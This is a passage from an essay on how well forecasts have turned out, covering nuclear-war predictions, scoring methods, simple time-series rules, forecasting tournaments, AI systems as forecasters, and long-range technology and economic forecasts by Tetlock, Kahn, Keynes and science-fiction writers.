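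This method uses common events to learn about a rare one, but it assumes that the same process produces both. Waltz would say that nuclear weapons change this process, because beyond some point escalating further could destroy the leader's own country. No war between nuclear powers has gone far enough to show whether he is right.

Braumoeller found that membership in the same international order, such as the Western alliance after 1945, seems to reduce conflict among members for a while. But these orders also make war between rival orders more likely. Shared membership could explain the peace in Western Europe without relying on nuclear weapons or a general dislike of war.

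Wars between states have recently become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted two conflicts between states in 2023, four in 2024 and eight in 2025, the most in any year since its records began in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026; Rustad, *Conflict trends*, 2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. Several of the other conflicts that year were much smaller, and there are far more countries now than in 1946. Even so, extrapolating the postwar decline in interstate war would have given a badly wrong forecast for the last few years.

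The great powers have still not fought each other directly. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought in 2025 but stopped within days. Supporters of deterrence can cite how quickly the fighting ended, but skeptics can answer that nuclear weapons did not prevent it.

### Snow's certainty

In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. The Cato Institute quotes this alongside other failed predictions of nuclear disaster, and Mueller uses it in the preface to *Atomic Obsession* as an example of a worst case that never came true.

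Snow had said that countries could agree to limit nuclear arms, which carried some risk, or the arms race would continue, more countries would join it, and some of the bombs would explode. He thought the motives hardly mattered, because if enough states built enough weapons, accident, folly or madness would eventually set one off.

Snow could reasonably predict that a bomb would go off eventually, but to predict it within ten years he needed to know each weapon's yearly chance of exploding, and he didn't. Suppose there are 30,000 weapons and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of exploding when it shouldn't. The chance of at least one such explosion in ten years is 95 percent. If the yearly chance per weapon is 1 in a million instead, the ten-year chance is 26 percent. Nobody in 1960 could have known which yearly figure was closer, and people could also lower it by adding locks and safety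 devices after each mishap.

A decade without the nuclear explosions Snow predicted shows that he should not have said "certainty", but it is only weak evidence against a forecast of 30 percent. The condition he attached to his prediction doesn't excuse the error either. Countries agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, but the superpowers kept building weapons and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the buildup and spread he feared mostly happened.

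### Kennedy's warning

On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons.

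By 1975, at most seven states had nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and India, which had tested a device the year before. Nine states have them today.

Kennedy's forecast was conditional, meaning that it described what would happen if a stated event occurred first. He said "unless we are successful" and "may", though people often cite the forecast as a failed prediction. He made it to win support for the treaty. Less than six months later, at his news conference of 12 September, he said that more than 90 governments had signed.

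A forecast is self-defeating when people who believe it act to stop it from coming true, as capitalists could after reading Marx. An alarming forecast may therefore look foolish in hindsight because people heeded it. But any failed alarmist can claim that his warning prevented the disaster, so the claim needs evidence that the warning led people to act and that their actions made the difference.

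In Kennedy's case, that evidence is mixed. The test ban treaty allowed underground tests, France and China refused to sign it, and a country can build a simple bomb without testing it. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty, American promises to defend allies, and pressure on governments that were considering a bomb probably did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Fear of a world with many nuclear powers helped motivate all of these, so the warnings may have mattered even if the test ban did little.

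Some of the error also came from treating countries that could build a bomb as if they would. Goldstein and Miller report in *Accidental War* that Snow had predicted 12 countries would be able to make the necessary material by 1965. Many governments that could afford a bomb decided they were safer or richer without one, and a trend in technical ability contains no information about that decision. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of 25-year proliferation forecasts is a fairer test of the experts than one president's argument for a treaty.

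A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by naming a government action in advance and giving two numbers, one for what happens if governments take that action and one for what happens if they don't. Then at least one of the forecasts can turn out to be wrong.

### Learning from a world that survived

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. UnHerd lists reasons he was wrong, but says the most disturbing point is that he was almost right. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported an American missile attack, which Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged to be a false alarm.

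People can look back on a quiet record only if they have survived. Imagine 100 worlds in which great-power war stayed as likely as before 1945, at two per century. After 80 years, about 20 have had no such war. Suppose that half of the other 80 had wars so destructive that nobody is left to make forecasts. That leaves 60 worlds with forecasters, a third of which have a quiet record. Taking the forecasters' survival as given lowers the odds for "the risk fell to zero" from five to one to three to one. If every such war were that destructive, all surviving forecasters would see a quiet record whatever the risk, so they could learn nothing about the risk from it.

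Philosophers disagree about whether to take the forecasters' survival for granted or treat it as evidence, since forecasters are more likely to exist in a safe world. If it counts as evidence, all 100 safe worlds have forecasters who see a quiet record, compared with 20 of the dangerous ones, so the odds are again five to one. This second approach seems better here, because people in 1945 could have written down both hypotheses and waited. But it is uncomfortable to rely heavily on this argument, because nobody would have been left to report the result if it had gone the other way.

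Near misses help forecasters estimate the risk of nuclear war because more people survive to report them, but turning them into a probability is mostly guesswork. Suppose there have been ten serious false alarms. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 60 percent. If each had a 1 in 5 chance, it was 11 percent. To choose between these figures, a forecaster would need to know what the officers on duty would have done under worse conditions, and their doing the right thing each time is only weak evidence of that.

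## How forecasters and simple rules do over a few years

People can compare thousands of forecasts on ordinary questions, looking up to about three years ahead, with what happened. They can't do this for nuclear war between great powers, because there has never been one. On most of the ordinary questions, simple rules such as "no change" or "extend the trend" have done about as well as experts. AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Experts have repeatedly underestimated it, and so have superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments.

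### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a forecast on a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

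Researchers also check calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events she gives a 70 percent chance will happen. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker 2026) uses an example from sports to show that good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. A market that gave every team a 50 percent chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting who will win. Its Brier score would be 0.25, whereas a market that gave one team in each game a 100 percent chance and was wrong in 1 percent of games would score 0.01.

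For a quantity such as life satisfaction, researchers measure how far the forecast was from the true value, and usually compare that error with the error of a no-change forecast. Without that comparison, anyone could look accurate by choosing a series that hardly moves.

### Simple rules and damped trends

The best evidence on simple rules comes from competitions that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized since 1982. Contestants see the earlier part of each time series and forecast the rest, which is withheld, up to 18 months ahead for monthly series and six years for yearly ones. The first competition used 1,001 series, mostly from business and economics, and the third, in 2000, used 3,003. In both, complicated statistical methods were on average no more accurate than simple ones, and averaging the forecasts from several methods was usually more accurate than using one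 method.

Complicated methods did better in later competitions. In the fourth, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, the pure machine learning entries did poorly. But the winner combined a neural network with a simple smoothing method and beat the organizers' benchmark, an average of three simple methods, by nearly 10 percent. Machine learning then won the fifth, on sales at Walmart stores. It does well when there are thousands of related series to learn from. Someone forecasting a social trend usually has one short series, so the older finding is probably the better guide.

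One simple method that did well is the damped trend, which Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed in 1985. It extends the current slope but shrinks it a little more each year:

forecast h years ahead = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × current slope

Here φ ranges from 0, which gives a forecast of no change, to 1, which gives ordinary trend extrapolation. Suppose φ is 0.8 and a series stands at 100 and is rising by 2 a year. The damped forecast is 103.9 after three years, compared with 106 for the straight line. After ten years it is 107.1, compared with 120, and it never passes 108.

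Damping helps partly because the measured slope contains noise. If the true slope is 1 per year and the forecaster measures 2, a straight-line forecast will be 3 too high after three years and 10 too high after ten. Damping also helps because slopes change. If a slope keeps on average 80 percent of its size each year, the expected slope h years from now is 0.8^h times the current one, and adding up those yearly gains gives the formula above.

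This seems to conflict with the record of UN demographers, who repeatedly and wrongly forecast that falling birth rates would level off. Damping also assumes that a trend will level off. That assumption was right on average across thousands of business series, many of which had short-lived slopes, but it can be badly wrong for a trend with a durable cause. For example, record life expectancy has risen by about three months a year since 1840. A forecaster who applied φ = 0.8 in 1840 would have expected a total further gain of one year, but the record rose by about forty. Forecasters normally estimate φ from the data, and for a series that steady the estimate would be close to 1.

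### Social scientists against simple rules

Most of Makridakis's series were economic, so they can't show whether people who study society can forecast it. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues tested this in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (2023), using two tournaments during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams of scientists made month-by month forecasts of up to twelve American measures: life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for Democrats, support for Republicans, political polarization, and six measures of either racial bias or bias about gender and careers.

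In the first tournament, 86 teams saw data from January 2017 to March 2020 and made 359 forecasts for the year starting in May 2020. In the second, 120 teams saw six more months of data and made 546 forecasts for the six months starting in November.

Grossmann and colleagues compared the teams with three simple rules: the historical mean, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those in the past), and a linear regression (which extends a straight line). On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these rules or the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. In the first tournament, they clearly beat all three rules on only one of the twelve measures. In the second, they did so on five, all measures of bias, but their errors on political polarization were about twice those of the linear regression.

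The social scientists' scores were also poor compared with those in Makridakis's competitions. Grossmann and colleagues divided each team's average error by the typical month-to-month change in the earlier data. The median entry in the fourth Makridakis competition had a ratio of 1.76, and the social scientists did worse on seven measures in the first tournament and five in the second. This is partly because the earlier data came from before the pandemic, when the series varied less.

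The pandemic makes this a useful test of forecasting through a sudden shock. Forecasts usually get less accurate further into the future, but in the first tournament the errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six. Many series jumped when the pandemic began and then drifted back toward their old levels, so forecasts that stayed close to the latest data missed the jump but were more accurate later. The teams that entered both tournaments cut their error for the same six months by about a fifth once they had seen data from the pandemic.

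The more accurate teams tended to combine several disciplines, use past data and simpler models, and have members who had published on the topic or entered forecasting competitions before. About half the teams used only theory or intuition, and in the first tournament their forecasts were not significantly better than the public's. Adding more predictors, such as the course of the pandemic, didn't help, and neither did being confident. Accuracy depended far more on the measure being forecast than on anything about the team. All the strategies and traits together explained only about 4 percent of the remaining variation.

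So subject knowledge helped somewhat, mostly when a team added it to past data. This test covered only one country in one unusual year, but the results are similar to what Makridakis found with far more time series.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022 to learn how people forecast technology. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some covering the next two or three years and others extending to 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, which were meant to encourage participants to forecast accurately and to give arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

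By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But the individual forecasters did not beat either a no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend.

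The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend. These simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or measures that change slowly.

The participants did much worse on AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

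| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four surprises count more like one, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

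Superforecasters could match the experts overall despite giving AI progress such low odds because average scores favor low probabilities when most of the events don't happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 38 questions each ask about a dramatic event and only one of the events occurs. Someone who says 3 percent every time has Brier scores that add up to 0.97, nearly all of it from the one event. Someone who says 15 percent every time gets 1.56. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster wins easily, even though she gave the one event that happened almost no chance. Her better average would be of little use to a government that needed to prepare for that event.

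### Why forecasters missed AI progress

Participants in the same tournament expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, so a general distrust of new technology would explain only their AI forecasts.

Another explanation is that superforecasters knew too little about AI. This fits the fact that AI experts gave two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did to the AI results that occurred. But experts expected more change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and this made the climate experts less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. So the AI experts' advantage may have come partly from the optimism people tend to have about their own field.

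The habits that make someone a good forecaster probably also caused some of the error. A good forecaster starts from a base rate, expects most dramatic events not to happen by the stated date, and discounts recent change. These habits cause little error when a measure changes slowly. If it grows by 1 percent a year and a forecaster allows for only half that growth, her forecast after three years is about 1.5 percent too low. The error is much larger for a measure that doubles every year, which grows eightfold in three years. A forecaster who halves that pace, expecting it to double every two years, forecasts a rise to 2.8 times the starting value and is too low by almost two thirds.

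Bad timing could also explain the miss. Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and investment in AI surged. If the surge caused the miss, people who forecast after it should have done better.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The survey published in February 2026 asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Five months later, the Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters.

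So the miss probably recurred, at least for the experts and the public, although matching human forecasters isn't the same as beating them. Superforecasters, who had expected the least of AI in 2022, expected the most on this question. Forecasting is the field they know best, which supports the explanation that they expected little in 2022 because they lacked knowledge of AI. But some of them gave an early date because the Institute tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by chance.

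This is one question from one survey, so it is weak evidence on its own. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. In November, one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. Some experts Alexander consulted still don't think there is a problem with how people forecast AI. His examples are again all failures, and one surprise can make several AI forecasts wrong at once. But forecasts erred in the same direction in 2022 and 2026, before and after the surge in investment, which is hard to explain by luck or timing.

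Forecasters' habits and gaps in their knowledge seem to be the best explanation. For a slow measure over the next three years, a forecaster should therefore start from no change or a damped trend, average in a few other people's forecasts, and depart from the result only for a specific reason. For a fast measure, she should first write down the figure that the recent pace implies, and lower it only if she has evidence of a coming slowdown.

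Even this can fail when the series is short. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, using a score on which zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's scores for the four quarters through the second quarter of 2025 as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. A straight line through these scores would have put the AI team at about −30 by spring 2026, but it scored −1.25. A no-change forecast would have missed by nearly 19 points.

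### AI systems as forecasters

In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best language models. It quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to catch up in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two. Cowen's estimate was much closer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

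Other comparisons give similar results. In the summer 2026 season, the Metaculus professionals beat the AI team by only 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance, though people still took the top four individual places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he cites a public leaderboard, which in August showed an AI system in first place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

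The main objection to the ForecastBench result comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the Institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Those forecasts came from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July of that year. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the Institute has to adjust for each question's difficulty. It admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result doesn't have this weakness, because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season.

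It is less clear what the AI systems are good at. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, and similar forecasting sites. Contestants see the crowd's current probability for each of these questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with that probability. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

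The Institute also runs basic models with and without the crowd's forecast. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the forecast and 68.1 with it. Copying the forecast would have scored 70.9. Results on market questions can therefore depend heavily on what a crowd already believes, though this doesn't show that the best systems, which are much more elaborate, copy the crowd. Someone asking how a new technology will change wages in her region will often have no crowd forecast to start from.

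### A million forecasts

*The knowability of the future*, which Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published in PNAS in October 2026, is the largest study of crowd forecasts so far. It covers 1,014,122 forecasts from ten years on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in twelve fields and with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events with a forecast probability of p percent happened about p percent of the time. But a perfectly calibrated forecast may still contain very little information, as Decker's sports example shows. Forecasts can therefore improve on calibration alone, although the economist Alex Tabarrok, who quotes the paper in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), comments that one "can’t beat that".

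The crowds' probabilities were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study. The probabilities became more accurate later mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

But the crowds overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. The technology result fits the forecasts about hydrogen and carbon capture. It suggests that people usually expect too much of technology, and that AI progress has been an exception. A forecaster who lowered every technology forecast on the basis of a million cases would improve most of them but make those about AI worse.

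Calibration can also change with the horizon. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analyzed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that on Kalshi the bias depended on the subject, the time left until the market resolved, and the combination of the two. A market's good record on elections a month away is therefore weak evidence that its prices for technology three years away are well calibrated.

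### Conditional and long-range questions

Someone forecasting the effects of a new technology often needs a conditional forecast, such as what will happen to wages if half of all firms adopt it. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he interviewed expect gradual improvement, think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters, and are building a test to measure the gap.

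Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. The opposition has an 80 percent chance of winning if the economy is bad and a 40 percent chance if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70 percent chance of staying bad, and a good one has a 20 percent chance of turning bad. The chance of a bad economy after the election is then 53 percent if the opposition wins and about 33 percent if it loses, even though who wins has no effect on the economy.

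A forecaster can remove this error by making separate forecasts for good and bad starting economies. Ten such background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many to ask people about, but an AI system could easily work through them. Checking the results is harder because nobody can rerun an election. The Institute is therefore using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but he thinks accuracy might drop by a similar amount in both when forecasters move from ordinary to causal questions.

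We can't use people's forecasting records over two or three years to decide whom to believe about the coming decades. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions answered so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

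## How forecasts made decades ahead have turned out

Testing the accuracy of 25-year forecasts means writing precise questions, collecting probabilities and waiting 25 years. Philip Tetlock is one of the few people who have done this. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-educated generalists about changes up to 25 years away. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared them with what had happened.

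### Nuclear weapons and borders

In 1988, 13 people forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also forecast which countries' borders would change, through secession or a shift in a boundary. For each case they estimated the chance of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they had worked on the topic professionally. There were 15 nuclear specialists across the 1988 and 1997 groups, and 9 border specialists.

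The questions covered slow changes that were possible but not obvious, which ruled out asking whether Iceland would become a nuclear power. Over 25 years, 12 percent of the nuclear questions and 23 percent of the border questions ended in a change. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Question and horizon | Always predict no change | Always predict the true base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
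|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule is hard to beat because it uses the true rates, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The nuclear specialists still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. They gave the countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average chance of 72 percent, while the generalists gave them 52 percent. The specialists also gave lower chances to the countries that never built a bomb, so they weren't simply predicting danger everywhere.

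Border specialists had no such advantage over generalists. They had given the borders that changed within 25 years an average 37 percent chance of changing, compared with 41 percent from generalists.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a bomb program takes years and depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of what makes a state break up. A nuclear specialist could ask whether a country had an active program, felt its existence was threatened, and might be swayed by allies or sanctions. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them, and named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. Kennedy, when he warned of 15 or 20 nuclear powers, had not distinguished between states that could build a bomb and states that would decide to.

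Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of the growth comes from the scoring, because longer periods contain more changes to miss. Comparing forecasters with the base-rate rule at the same horizon corrects for this. The border forecasters' error was about a third below the rule's at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth below at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was still only half the rule's at 25 years.

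Many forecasters also failed to raise their probabilities enough for the longer periods. If the chance of an event in one five-year period is f and stays the same, the chance that it happens at least once in T such periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

so a 20 percent chance over 5 years becomes 36 percent over 10 and 67 percent over 25. Most people who started at 10 percent or more ended up below the figure this formula gives. The nuclear specialists came closest to it.

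All the nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, so chance could have changed them considerably. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by rescoring the forecasts as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also built bombs. The specialists' lead shrank but didn't disappear. The specialists also gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the generalists gave 13 percent, so a single nuclear war would have put the generalists ahead on that question.

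### *The Year 2000*

Tetlock's forecasters chose among known possibilities, but people who forecast technology also have to guess what people will invent. The most famous attempt is *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, and Anthony Wiener. It lists a hundred innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

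Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate all hundred of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, and on average they judged about 45 to have come true in time. Kahn and Wiener had expected far more. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, though it isn't certain what they meant by agreeing. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found a clue to their expectations in a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which the book describes as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range covers probabilities from 17 to 83 percent, so each of the first hundred should have had a better than 83 percent chance.

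Albright's panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but less than half in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright attributes the success in computing to falling costs, which let more people experiment, and what they learned lowered costs further. Forecasters of computing therefore had a self-sustaining trend to extrapolate, unlike those who predicted human hibernation.

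The economist John Kay argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more change than occurred. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Some of the changes that didn't happen were feasible but unpopular, and Kay's example was the automated grocery store.

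The grocery store example suggests that it is easier to forecast a device than what people will do with it. *Futurism's Track Record*, which draws on many old predictions, gives the same impression. On that reading, futurists were fairly good at predicting what would be feasible, too optimistic about dates, and poor at predicting long-term social consequences. The research firm Arb's scoring of predictions from three science fiction writers' nonfiction, nearly all for 30 or more years ahead, offers a rough test. Karnofsky reports the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The table leaves out predictions that Arb found ambiguous or called near misses.

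| Writer | Correct on what technology could do | Correct on its effects in the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Robert Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three predicted the technology better than the social changes. The social predictions may have been bolder, which could explain part of the gap.

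### Keynes's two forecasts

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He also thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work.

In 1930, Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which implied growth of between 1.4 and 2.1 percent a year. With four years to go, income per person is roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and six or seven times in the United States, so he was right about income. He also predicted a 15-hour working week, but full-time workers in Britain, who worked about 47 hours a week in 1929, still work about 37. The average including part-timers is about 32.

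Keynes's forecasts of income and working hours drew on the same gains in productivity. If the share of people with jobs stays constant, income per person grows in proportion to output per hour multiplied by hours worked. For British income per person to rise fivefold while the working week fell from 47 hours to 32, output per hour had to reach about 7.3 times its 1930 level. With that productivity, people could have worked 15 hours a week and still had 2.3 times their 1930 income. To combine a 15-hour week with a fourfold rise in income, the bottom of Keynes's range, output per hour would have had to reach 12.5 times its 1930 level.

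Keynes was right that people would be able to afford much more free time, but he couldn't infer from income growth how much they would take. A higher hourly wage makes time off easier to afford, but it also increases the pay lost for each hour off. Keynes expected people's basic needs to be satisfied, but people found new things to buy, many of which didn't exist in 1930. Many employers also kept offering jobs only at full-time hours. People did take some of the gain as longer schooling and retirement, which figures for weekly hours don't count.

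Keynes would have done better by extending the past trend in working hours. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that the British working week was about 57 hours in 1870. A straight line from there through 47 hours in 1929 reaches 30 hours in 2030. That is too low for full-time workers, but much closer than the 15 hours he forecast.

Keynes's broader claim that the economic problem might be solved within a century assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. Neither condition held, but income still ended up in the range he forecast, so the failed conditions do little to explain why his forecast about working hours was wrong.

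### Whether futurists did well or badly

Karnofsky wanted to answer people who dismiss AI forecasts on the grounds that nobody can foresee the distant future. He examined predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Of the 389 predictions with a clear result, 171 (44 percent) were correct. He judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and concluded that casual predictions by novelists had done well enough for more careful ones to deserve attention.

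The programmer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found three with enough clear predictions to score. They were right 3, 7 and 10 percent of the time. He blames their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood. He says people with deep knowledge of their field, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, did much better. But he admits that he picked these experts from memory because he thought their records were good. Tetlock's border specialists also knew their subject well, but that didn't improve their forecasts.

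Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, while Luu counts them as misses. But even if all 69 of the novelists' ambiguous predictions and near misses are counted as wrong, their combined score falls only from 44 to 37 percent, still far above that of Luu's futurists.

Vague predictions are a bigger problem. Most of the novelists' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually used the novelist's average time horizon instead. Arb also gave full marks to a passage made up mostly of questions about whether computers would make sport too predictable. Luu would have excluded it, along with statements that something "may well" happen.

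The inventor Ray Kurzweil shows how much scoring can matter, because he and several other people have scored his predictions.

| Predictions | What counts as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 147 made since the 1990s, by Kurzweil's own account | Right, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| 59 from a Wikipedia list that a business partner cited in support of the 86%, scored by Luu | Right as written | 7% |
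| 105 about 2019, with volunteers' ratings as Karnofsky reads them | "True" or "weakly true", leaving out undecided ratings | About 25% |
| The same 105, with the same ratings as Luu reads them | Average rating rounds to "true" | 3% |

The last two rows use the same predictions and the same ratings, but one figure is about eight times the other. Luu's reading is too strict for someone who wants to know whether Kurzweil saw roughly what was coming, and Karnofsky's is too generous for someone who has to act on a specific prediction. Scores can differ even when raters use the same scale. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model apply Arb's scale to an Asimov article, and its scores agreed with Arb's on only 7 of 10 matched predictions.

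Muehlhauser looked for a better record of long-range forecasts and mostly gave up. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he explains that old forecasts rarely come with probabilities, and that nobody recorded what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time. Many are also too vague to score. A 1964 forecast expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could describe a chess computer or something that still didn't exist then. He also commissioned Bryce Space and Technology's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-term Forecasts*, but found its results hard to learn from too.

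A few of the forecasts he lists are precise enough to check. One from 1980 put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was only a few percent too high. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, about 3 percent above the true figure of about 370. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overstated the rise by about a quarter. A steady series does not guarantee an accurate forecast either. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) reports that many major studies overestimated US energy use in 2000 because forecasters allowed too little for surprises.

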